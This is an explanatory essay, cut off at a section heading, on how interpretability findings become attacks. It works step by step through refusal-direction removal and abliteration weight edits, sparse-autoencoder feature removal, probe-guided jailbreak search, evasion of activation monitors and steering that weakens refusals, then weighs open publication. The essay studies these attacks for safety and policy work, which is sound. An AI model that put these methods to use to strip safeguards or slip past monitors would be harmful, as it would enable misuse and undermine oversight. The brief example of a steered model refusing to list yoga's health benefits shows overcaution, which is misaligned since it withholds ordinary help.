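# Interpretability tools as a means of attack, and whether to restrict their publication

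## Model internals, safeguards and dual-use research

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Many of the people who do this work want to make AI systems safer, and one behaviour they study is refusal, as when a chatbot declines to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A good explanation of refusal identifies the part of the computation that produces it, and anyone who knows this and can alter the model may be able to switch refusal off. Whether to publish such an explanation depends largely on who can access a model's internals and on what attackers could already do without the paper.

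### Weights, activations and directions

A language model takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and predicts the next token. Its weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine what it computes, and they stay the same for every user and request. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, so they differ from one request to the next.

Most current chatbots are transformers, a design that stacks many layers on top of one another. For each token the model keeps a running vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, and each layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer ℓ as

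h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h is the residual stream and h′ is the same vector after attention has added to it (the formula leaves out a rescaling step). Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network inside the layer, transforms the information at each token separately. Because every layer adds to the vector, its value at any depth is the starting vector for the input plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers can therefore work out what each component contributed, and they can also add a contribution of their own.

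A list of *d* activations marks a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. Multiplying the activations by a concept's direction, entry by entry, and summing the results measures how strongly the concept is present. For example, in two dimensions with the direction (0.6, 0.8), activations of (3, 4) score 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so the concept is strongly present, while activations of (4, −3) score 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Adding the direction to the activations should push the model's behaviour towards the concept, and subtracting it should push the behaviour away.

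This is a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that fits some concepts but not others. It fits refusal fairly well. Researchers have found a refusal direction, whose strength largely determines whether a model refuses a request, though Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may not capture everything about how a model represents refusal.

### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

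A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to detect a property such as harmful intent. The simplest kind does the multiplication above with a direction learned from labelled examples, and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes that check for cyberattack requests in the public versions of Gemini, Google's main language model.

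Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, or subtracting one from them, as it runs. The vector usually comes from comparing activations on texts that show a behaviour with activations on texts that show its opposite. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient insists it was only stress. Steering can make the chatbot stick to its assessment.

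Sparse autoencoders deal with a different difficulty, which is that a single number inside a model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to split activations into many features, each ideally with one meaning. Its training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z holds the strengths of the features and D(z) is the attempt to rebuild the activations h from them. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. One protective use is erasure: a method named PISCES finds the features for a topic such as bomb-making, then edits the weights that write those features into the residual stream.

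### Trained refusals and provider-run safeguards

A model that has only learned to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests, so developers train it further. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect people's judgements of which answers are better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. They also add training examples aimed specifically at safety. For Gemini, for example, Google built a set of harmful queries in about 20 categories, written partly by experts and partly by models.

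All of this works by changing the weights. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do, not in a separate list of forbidden topics, and the knowledge behind a refused answer is usually still there. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

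Filters and monitors are separate programs that a provider runs around the model. When the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, which are AI systems that check for misuse. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also offered a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these external safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company kept the same split for version 5.1 in September.

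Some monitors, such as probes, are products of interpretability. A probe adds little computation because it reads activations the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues' best probes detected cyberattack requests about as well as a full language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) explains that a probe can also score each token as the model produces it and flag misuse partway through an answer.

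*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a system that uses a probe to screen all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive check. The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours, hired attackers found no single method that drew answers to all eight test questions about weapons of mass destruction in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is strong evidence that this one system resists attackers who can only write prompts, but it doesn't show that every probe would. Kramár and colleagues concede that their own techniques did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

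### Open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, and nobody can withdraw them once they are released. A closed model stays on its provider's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, up to full release of weights, training data and code. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source" because most developers who release weights keep the training data and code to themselves. At an intermediate level of access, some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model, meaning train it further on their own examples, and researchers have weakened safeguards that way without seeing the weights.

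Closed and open-weight models differ in their attack surface, the set of points at which an attacker can act on a system. An attacker targeting a closed model is mostly limited to prompts. A prompt that gets past the safeguards, known as a jailbreak, can work on both kinds of model, but the provider of a closed model can watch for it, patch the system and ban the account. With an open-weight model, the attacker can also retrain the weights, edit them directly or alter the activations during a run. Deleting an external filter is trivial, as Casper and colleagues note, because any such filter would run on the attacker's own machine. The only safeguards included in the downloaded weights are those added by training, and the attacker can change those too.

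Some safeguards are harder to undo than others. Casper and colleagues report that leaving a whole field of dangerous science out of the training data can produce fairly durable protection, since the model never learns the material. The same approach hasn't worked for simpler tendencies such as refusing.

Steering and weight editing need access to a model's internals, so an attacker who has downloaded a model can apply an interpretability finding to it directly. The finding can help only indirectly against a closed model. Barez and colleagues suggest that someone who knows which features a monitor checks might write prompts that leave those features inactive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use an open-weight model to look for flaws that similar closed models share. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could apply findings to it directly, but no such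 theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

Mistakes are also harder to correct in open models. When outside testers found that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Developers also can't readily see what happens to downloaded copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes watermarks and fingerprints that could help trace modified versions to their source, but both are harder to maintain once users control the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight models at less than a year, so a method that removes safeguards from open models applies to capabilities that were recently at the frontier.

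### Dual use, information hazards and uplift

Dual-use research is done for good purposes, but its results could also help someone cause harm. The debate about it is oldest in the life sciences, where the United States government formerly had a category, dual use research of concern (DURC), for work with serious potential for misuse. Interpretability fits the general definition well. A method that corrects a factual error in a model can also introduce one, and Barez and colleagues observe that steering can induce harmful behaviour as easily as suppress it.

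The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea without details can also be hazardous, because a skilled person may be able to work out the rest, and merely knowing that something is possible can encourage others to try. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can add to the danger by showing an adversary where to look. The paper catalogues harms and deliberately does not weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so a finding can be an information hazard and still be well worth publishing.

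To weigh the harm of a finding, one has to know its counterfactual uplift, which is what it gives an attacker beyond what other available means already gave. Anthropic uses "uplift" in much this sense for help with serious harm that malicious actors could not have got from other sources, such as search engines. A high success rate doesn't establish high uplift. Suppose a paper describes a way to remove refusals from an open-weight model, and it works every time. The uplift is close to nothing if attackers could already do the same by retraining the model for a few dollars, but large if the old way took an expert a month and the new one takes a beginner an afternoon.

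The measure can miss a large increase in risk that builds up through small ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this warning about model releases, where it calls the same idea "marginal risk". If reviewers compare each new release only with the one before, they may find every increase acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

### Four kinds of release

"Publishing" a piece of interpretability research can mean several things, and they ask different amounts of an attacker.

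The least that researchers can release is an explanation, meaning the text, equations and results of a paper. A reader who wants to misuse it has to build the tools first. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of how to test claims about a model's components, names dual use as its main negative effect, because more precise ways of locating and altering a mechanism could help someone target a model's weaknesses. The paper reports summary results on simple prompts and a small model, and releases no harmful prompts or deployment method.

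Published code saves others much of the work of building a tool, and it may run on models it was never tested on. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which presents a method for finding features across a model's layers, came with research code and nothing else.

Trained interpretability artefacts, such as sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors, spare the user the computation needed to train them, which can be considerable. Barez and colleagues mention thousands of hours of processor time for a related tool on a mid-sized model. An artefact is usually tied to the model whose activations it was trained on, so the risk depends heavily on which model that is. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) released its trained sparse autoencoders on the grounds that they were for small and medium-sized models and had "no demonstrated dual-use risk".

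An edited model takes the least skill to use, because someone can download and run it without understanding how refusal works. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards.

Existing publication checks don't cover papers, code, trained artefacts and edited models equally. *ScopeSAE* and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* both answer that the checklist question about safeguards for "data or models that have a high risk for misuse" does not apply to them. An edited model with its refusals removed would clearly fall under that wording, and a trained artefact might. A paper that explained how to remove the refusals and included working code could truthfully give the same answer as these two.

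## How knowledge of a model's internals becomes an attack

The refusal direction is the best-documented interpretability finding that also works as an attack. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the activations that they could remove to stop the model refusing harmful requests, or add to make it refuse harmless ones. Much of the later work on refusal builds on or disputes this experiment.

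### Finding the direction

The method compares averages. Arditi and colleagues gave each model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the activations at the same point in the computation each time. If μ is the average over the harmful requests and ν the average over the harmless ones, then

d = μ − ν and r = d / ‖d‖

where ‖d‖ is the length of d, so r points the same way as d and has a length of 1. Every request has its own topic and wording, which leave traces in the activations. Averaging over many requests cancels most of those traces and keeps what the harmful requests have in common.

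Real models have thousands of activations at each point, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations average (4, 3) on harmful requests and (1, −1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, √(9 + 16) = 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8).

A difference between averages is only a correlation, since a model might compute something that differs between harmful and harmless requests without using it. Arditi and colleagues therefore took the difference at many points in each model and tested each resulting vector on further requests. They kept the vector that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, with little change to other behaviour.

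### Removing and adding it

To remove the direction from activations x, one subtracts as much of r as x contains:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The product r·x is the score from the previous section, which measures how strongly the direction r is present in x. For r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5), the score is 3 + 4 = 7. Subtracting 7r = (4.2, 5.6) from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose score is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The part of x at right angles to r doesn't change, which helps explain how the operation can disable one behaviour and leave most others intact.

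Removing r erases the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, because they differ only along r. The harmful average (4, 3) and the harmless average (1, −1) both become (1.12, −0.84). Individual requests can still differ in other directions, so some information about harm may survive. Later layers could also add the direction back, so Arditi and colleagues removed it throughout the model.

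For the opposite test, they added the full difference d to the activations. In the example, adding (3, 4) to the harmless average (1, −1) gives exactly the harmful average (4, 3). The models then refused requests they would normally answer. Google's Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the two tests show that refusal depends on this direction and that adding it is enough to produce a refusal.

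Both operations so far happen while the model runs, but the removal can also be permanent. Each layer's contribution to the residual stream comes from multiplying some internal vector z by a matrix W, which is a grid of weights. Removing r from the result has the same effect as removing it from the matrix:

Wz − r(r·Wz) = (W − r rᵀW)z

The bracket on the right does not depend on z, and therefore not on the request, so someone can compute it once and store it in place of W. If they edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream in this way, along with the starting vectors, nothing in the model can write along r. Arditi and colleagues show that the edited model behaves exactly as the original does when r is removed while it runs.

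People now call this edit abliteration. It requires harmful requests to find the direction, but no examples of harmful answers and no retraining. The result is an ordinary model file, and many such files now circulate.

### What the edit achieved

Arditi and colleagues first tested removing the direction on 100 harmful requests. They counted stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" in the answers. They also had a separate model judge whether each answer was unsafe, since a model that stops apologising but produces nonsense has not complied. The unmodified models refused nearly every request. Removing the direction reduced refusals and increased unsafe answers.

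A further test used 159 harmful requests and six models, three from Meta's Llama-2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen family. The Llama-2 results depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's request. The edited Llama-2 models complied with 61% to 80% of requests without a system prompt, but with the default one the smallest model complied with 23%, the middle one with 7% and the largest with 4%. The edited Qwen models complied with 75% to 84% with or without the system prompt. Without the attack, the Llama-2 models complied with at most 0.5% of requests and the Qwen models with 7% to 9.5%.

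For open-weight models the higher figures matter more, because anyone who has the weights can leave out the system prompt. The lower figures are still informative, because if a few lines of text can restore most refusals after the direction is removed, refusal probably doesn't depend on that direction alone. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but in further tests Arditi and colleagues found that this difference in wording did not fully explain the gap.

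"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" also compares the edit with prompt-based jailbreaks. One of the strongest, GCG, searches for a string of characters to append to a request, and in its usual form runs a new search for every request. On the two smaller Qwen models, the single edit succeeded about as often as GCG (79.2% against 79.5% on one, and 84.3% against 83.5% on the other). On Llama-2 with the system prompt, GCG did better than the edit, succeeding 28% to 36% of the time.

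The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities. Arditi and colleagues tested the original and edited versions on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics. For the largest model in each family, scores on these tests changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to what models tend to refuse, so the drop is less surprising.

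In a smaller experiment, Arditi and colleagues connected the refusal direction to attacks that use only text. They measured the direction's strength as the smallest Qwen model read harmful requests, with and without a GCG-style string that worked on that model. The direction was strong for the requests alone and when random text of the same length was appended, but the adversarial string reduced it to about the level of harmless requests. Some of the model's attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) also shifted their attention from the harmful request to the string. The string seems to have had roughly the same effect as editing the model, though the experiment covered only one string on one model.

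Arditi and colleagues present the work as proof that such a direction exists and say their method of finding it is probably not the best. They warn that the result may not hold for larger models or for proprietary ones, which they did not test. They also don't know what the direction represents. They call it the "refusal direction" because of its effect, but it may represent something closer to "harm" or "danger". They published the method, judging that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights.

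### One direction or several

Later researchers confirmed that a direction can control refusal but disputed that there is only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of comparing averages. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until adding it turned refusal on and removing it turned refusal off without changing answers to harmless requests. Removing the directions they found was about as effective as removing those of Arditi and colleagues, and did less damage. For instance, the drop in TruthfulQA scores was about 40% smaller on average.

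They then looked for whole regions of directions that pass the same test, and found cones. A cone built on the perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N is the set of all sums

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero

In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), this region is the upper right quarter of the plane, which includes the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example. If every direction in such a region controls refusal, a researcher who looks for one direction will find one. Arditi and colleagues' experiment would then have given the same result, but their title would be wrong to say that a "single" direction controls refusal.

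Finding a cone of refusal directions does not establish whether they are separate mechanisms. If two directions are at right angles, removing one leaves the other unchanged at that point in the model. It can still change how strongly the other appears in later layers, because those layers do more than add and scale their inputs. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore count two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the other unaffected across the layers, and they found several refusal directions that meet this stricter standard.

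*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models refuse in the same way regardless of the reason. A chatbot may decline because a request is dangerous, because it lacks the ability, or because the question is incomplete. The researchers computed a separate direction for each of 11 such categories in three open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, values were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0.

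Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions in Gemma 2 9B pushed the refusal rate above 90% for harmful and harmless requests alike. The refusals differed in style. One direction produced reminders that the model is not human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced moral objections. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for an explanation and found a core set of features shared by many kinds of refusal, along with specialised features for particular styles and topics.

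The directions differed more in their effects when the researchers removed them. They measured what share of a mixed set of refusals each removal turned into non-refusals. In Gemma 2 9B, removing a direction computed from a single category turned at most 14% into non-refusals, while removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 81%. The mixed direction also had the largest effect in the other two models, at 70% in Llama 3 8B and 87% in Qwen 7B. So removing a single direction can still eliminate most refusals, if that direction captures what the different kinds of refusal have in common.

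This dispute matters more for the theory of refusal than for attackers, who can remove more than one direction. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reports a success rate of about 96% on Qwen2-7B when researchers removed several directions, against 78% for one. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Exploring the multi dimensional refusal subspace*, claims that the original one-direction method no longer works on recent models, particularly those above 4 billion parameters, and that its success rate can fall to 0% on models such as Llama 3.2 3B, while removing several directions still works. This is one person's informal report, and Joad and colleagues' results with mixed directions suggest that such failures may depend partly on how one computes the direction. If the report is right, developers have made the simplest version of the attack obsolete on some models, but attackers can replace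 it with a method from the same research that corrected the theory.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A model may still represent a request as harmful after its refusals have been removed. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao and colleagues found a direction for harmfulness that differs from the refusal direction. Steering models with the harmfulness direction led them to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering with the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's internal assessment of whether the instruction was harmful, so a model can also refuse a request that it represents as harmless.

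A model's signals for harmfulness and refusal appear in different places. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal just after it, where the model is about to answer. It adds that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the harmfulness signal remains. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also treats harm features and refusal features as distinct sets.

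*HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks can suppress both the harm and refusal directions before the model begins its answer, and proposes training that ties the two together as a defence. Still, recognising a dangerous request and declining it are partly different computations, so an attacker can interfere with the second without changing the model's understanding of the request. This helps explain how a small edit can have such a large effect.

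### Reasoning models

The models in the original experiment answered immediately, so any decision to refuse had to come before the first word of the answer. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, often many sentences long, and the decision could form anywhere in it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open reasoning models of about 7 to 20 billion parameters.

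Each of four models produced five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, and then five answers from each chain. In all four, answers to the same request were much more consistent in complying or refusing when they came from the same chain, so part of the decision happens during the reasoning. In one small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the chain often determined whether the model complied. For the same request, one opening sentence could make compliance nearly certain, while another with almost the same meaning made refusal nearly certain. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the outcome took shape more gradually.

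Removing a refusal direction still increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models, but less reliably than in models without a chain of thought. It also typically lowered scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value, whereas the original edit had barely changed scores on general tests. Worse reasoning makes a model with its refusals removed less useful to an attacker. On this evidence the edit is a weaker attack on reasoning models, though Yamaguchi and colleagues tested only four, and only with single directions.

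### Removing sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder offers finer control than a direction, because a researcher can switch off its features individually. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched for sets of features whose removal turns a refusal into compliance. They succeeded on 33% of harmful prompts with Gemma 2 2B and 70% with Llama 3.1 8B. When they instead removed the same number of randomly chosen active features, they had no successes on Llama and five on Gemma, out of 861 prompts. The features they identified therefore contribute to refusal.

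Some of those features were inactive on the prompts where they turned out to matter. When the researchers removed only the active features, many of the attacks failed. Apparently, removing the active features activates others that serve the same function. Prakash and colleagues compare this to the hydra, which grew new heads when it lost one. Such redundancy may be why removing one component sometimes fails to remove refusal.

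The method found features that matter, but they were hard to interpret. Some related to harm or violence, but automatically generated descriptions linked most to programming constructs and punctuation. Prakash and colleagues also assigned features to types of harm based on which prompts activated them, and human annotators' labels matched these assignments only 13% of the time.

This attack is less practical than removing a direction. Finding the features takes thousands of runs of the model, and the attack succeeded less often on the smaller of the two models. The attacker must be able to read and change the activations, and needs a sparse autoencoder trained on that model. Prakash and colleagues ran no experiments on closed models and used autoencoders that were already public. Joad and colleagues had to leave Qwen 7B out of their feature analysis because they found no public autoencoder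 for that version, so releasing trained artefacts does affect what outsiders can do.

### Using internal signals to find jailbreak prompts

The methods above change the model, but knowledge of internals can also help an attacker write a prompt that works on the unmodified model. Automated jailbreak searches usually try many variants of a prompt and check the model's output for each one, which is slow. A signal from inside the model can show earlier whether a variant is closer to working.

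*Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) reports attack success rates of 80% to 95% on four open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, often within minutes or seconds. A standard version of GCG succeeded 85% of the time on the Qwen model and 53% on the Gemma model, but 6% and 0% on the two Llama models. The paper's attack requires full access to the model, including its weights.

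In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) sped up an existing jailbreak attack, with little or no gain in its success rate. They trained probes to predict from activations partway through a model whether it would refuse, and the best were right more than 99% of the time on held-out prompts. They then used such probes to guide AutoDAN, a program that repeatedly rewords a jailbreak prompt and keeps the most promising versions. On a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the guided version cut the time for each round of the search by up to 72% and succeeded on 82% of requests, compared with 89% for ordinary AutoDAN. On two smaller models, the fastest guided versions took roughly half as long or less, with similar or slightly higher success rates.

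In a control experiment on the smaller models, Collu and colleagues reversed the signal, so that the search favoured prompts the probe predicted the model would refuse. If the attack had depended on the probe's signal, its success rate should have collapsed. It barely changed, staying at 89% or above, so rewording alone seems to have been enough to break these models. The researchers did not run the reversed test on the largest model, but the signal probably mattered more there, because a probe that read the activations very early in the computation led to much worse results than a later one.

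Understanding one successful jailbreak technique may not help much in understanding another. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 techniques and trained probes on five open models to predict which would succeed. The probes were at least 70% accurate on techniques they had seen in training but often did worse than guessing on new ones, which suggests that different jailbreaks exploit different mechanisms. The researchers also used the probes to alter the models' activations, and could reduce the rate of harmful compliance or nearly double it.

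Prompts optimised against internal signals can also make a harmful request register as harmless, so monitors that read activations can be evaded as well.

An attacker who holds a model's weights can edit out its refusals, and so has little need for a clever prompt. Faster prompt search matters mainly if the prompts also work on models whose weights the attacker can't access. Collu and colleagues tested whether prompts transferred between their three open models. Prompts that a guided search found on the 27-billion-parameter model worked on up to 74% of requests to a small Llama model and up to 50% of requests to a small Qwen model. Prompts from ordinary AutoDAN worked on 66% and 27%, respectively. Prompts found on the small models worked on at most 38% of requests to the large one, whichever version of the search was used.

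Neither Collu and colleagues nor Winninger and colleagues tried their prompts on a closed model. Arditi and colleagues noted in 2024 that it was unclear how well prompts optimised on open-weight models transfer to systems that outsiders can only query. Closed models also have their providers' external safeguards, so successful transfer from one open model to another is at best indirect evidence of a threat to closed models.

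### Steering that weakens safeguards by accident

Steering can weaken a model's refusals even when that isn't the aim. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) added random directions to the activations of several open models. Without steering, the models complied with none of the harmful requests in the test, but steering raised the compliance rate to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. A separate model graded the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe, so they don't add to these rates.

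The researchers also steered Llama 3.1 8B with each of 1,000 meaningful features from a sparse autoencoder, testing each feature on 100 harmful requests. On average, 4.6% of the answers were harmful, the same as for random directions. But 817 features produced a harmful answer to at least one request, and the worst did so for 35. Many of the most damaging features had innocuous labels, such as "brand identity". Whether a feature produced harmful answers in one category of request did little to predict whether it would in others, so a provider could not easily screen for dangerous features with a short test.

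The researchers found that the harmful features were almost at right angles to a known refusal direction, so steering with them did not work by cancelling that direction. Steering was most effective in the early and middle parts of the model, and they suggest that it disturbs the process by which a refusal forms. A developer therefore can't show that a steering vector is safe just by checking that it is unrelated to refusal.

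If a developer steers a chatbot towards a house style and it loses a few percent of its refusals, that is a safety defect. An attacker can exploit it by retrying with other directions. Korznikov and colleagues also took random directions that had each made a model comply with one harmful request, combined them into a single vector, and tested it on 99 other requests. On Falcon3-7B, harmful compliance rose from 5.7% with ordinary random steering to 63.4%. On Llama 3.1 70B, it reached 50.4%, about double the rate with random steering. On one large Qwen model, however, the combined vector did worse than random steering.

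*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar side effect from steering meant for practical uses. One vector made a model more compliant in general, and another made it write its answers in JSON, a standard data format. Both made existing jailbreaks more effective. The success rate of TAP, an automated attack, rose from 20% to 34% with the compliance vector and to 26% with the JSON vector.

An attacker who uses steering needs the unusual ability to steer the model and read its answers, but does not need its weights. Korznikov and colleagues demonstrated this through a public API run by the interpretability company Goodfire. They described the target as a production model, but it was Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights anyone can download, so they did not attack a closed model. Their result still shows that an attacker who only rents access to a model can have enough access to use this method.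 A company that let customers steer its closed model could face the same problem unless it also checked the answers.

### Access and evidence

None of the studies in the table attacked a closed model.

| Route | Access needed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusal directions | Weights, or the ability to change activations | Strong for open chat models: 13 models in Arditi and colleagues, with later support. Weaker for reasoning models: four in Yamaguchi and colleagues |
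| Removing sparse-autoencoder features | Activations that the attacker can change, and an autoencoder trained on that model | Moderate: two small open models in Prakash and colleagues, with a clear control |
| Searching for jailbreak prompts with internal signals | Activations; full access for Winninger and colleagues' method | Moderate for speed, mixed for success: six open models across two studies. Transfer tested only between open models |
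| Steering, by accident or on purpose | The ability to steer and read answers | Good for an accidental effect in several open model families; the deliberate version varies widely between models |

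## The case for open publication

Arditi and colleagues knew they were publishing a working attack. In April 2024, about two months before their paper came out, they described the method in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and linked to code that readers could run. In a short section on whether to publish, they concluded that they should, mainly because attackers could already do the same thing by other means.

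### Attackers already had the means

Arditi and colleagues concluded that disclosing their method introduced no new risk, for two reasons. Earlier researchers had shown that anyone could cheaply undo a chat model's safety training by fine-tuning it on malicious examples. The developers of every chat model in the study had also released its base version, which had no safety training.

The result was further evidence that safety training is brittle. They also hoped it would inform decisions about releasing the weights of more powerful models and push developers towards sturdier safeguards. So someone can favour publishing this research and still oppose releasing the weights of the most capable models. The finding is a reason for caution about releasing weights, and developers and regulators can act on it only if they know about it.

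The same section of the post weakens this argument by calling the method "even simpler and cheaper" than fine-tuning. Such a method helps attackers at least a little, and small contributions add up. Suppose that removing a model's safeguards takes 100 hours of skilled work, and that five research groups in turn publish papers that each cut the remaining time by 40%. Every group can truthfully write that attackers already had a way to remove the safeguards, but after the fifth paper the job takes less than eight hours.

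Supporters of publication can answer that fine-tuning was already so cheap that the new method saved attackers little. That is a good answer for determined attackers, since a small cost won't stop them. It is less convincing for people who are merely curious or impatient, and there turned out to be many of them. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later commented on the post that publication had seemed "clearly fine" at the time because anyone who really cared could fine-tune a model, and one such person was enough to supply everyone else. He now thinks this underestimated demand. The new method was easier than fine-tuning, other people wrote good libraries and tutorials for it, and thousands of edited models followed.

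Nanda still guesses that open models without refusals would have been available without the paper, and that the paper's effect on research outweighs its other effects. The paper probably made more people aware that the safeguards are fragile, but Nanda doesn't know whether that changed anything. Nanda is not a neutral judge, so the admission about demand deserves more weight than these reassuring guesses.

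### What outsiders need

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability research is in a race with the growing power of AI models, and is more likely to succeed in time if the whole scientific community takes part. He thinks the field suits academic and independent researchers because it resembles basic science and much of it doesn't need huge amounts of computing power. The essay does not discuss dangerous findings, but outside researchers can build only on results they have seen. Companies also have a reason to keep results to themselves. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage.

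The refusal research came from the kind of people Amodei wants to recruit. The paper lists Arditi as "Independent", and the project grew out of a training programme for new researchers. Nanda reports that the paper inspired research at all the leading AI companies, and that for a while many people named it when asked what had drawn them to the field. Little of that could have happened if one company had kept the result to itself.

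Auditors and small developers have a more practical need for published research. A company that lets customers steer its model should know that steering can accidentally weaken refusals, and an auditor has to know about an attack to test for it. Mark Surman argues more broadly in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026) that the choice between open and closed AI affects "who gets to build, audit, and compete". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in a July 2026 letter that open-weight models are easier to safeguard because a broad community can examine them, as Wright (2026) reports in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes a letter from the same summer in which Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations asked policymakers for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Surman,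 Huang and the signatories were defending open models, not open publication, but the two are connected because people who can download a model's weights will find fewer flaws in it if the methods for finding them are secret.

In September 2026, Anthropic researchers used abliteration to test GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. According to Wright, the original model scored about 90% on three public tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests, and the edited version scored 3%, 2% and 12%. Outsiders had exposed a serious weakness using a public method and public weights, much as Huang's argument predicts. But they could not repair the copies people had already downloaded. Anthropic is also a large competitor of Z.ai with its own interpretability team, so it didn't need open publication the way a small auditor would.

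Critics can reply that researchers and auditors could receive sensitive findings privately. Someone would then have to decide who qualifies, and an independent researcher, as Arditi was in 2024, might not qualify.

### Rediscovery

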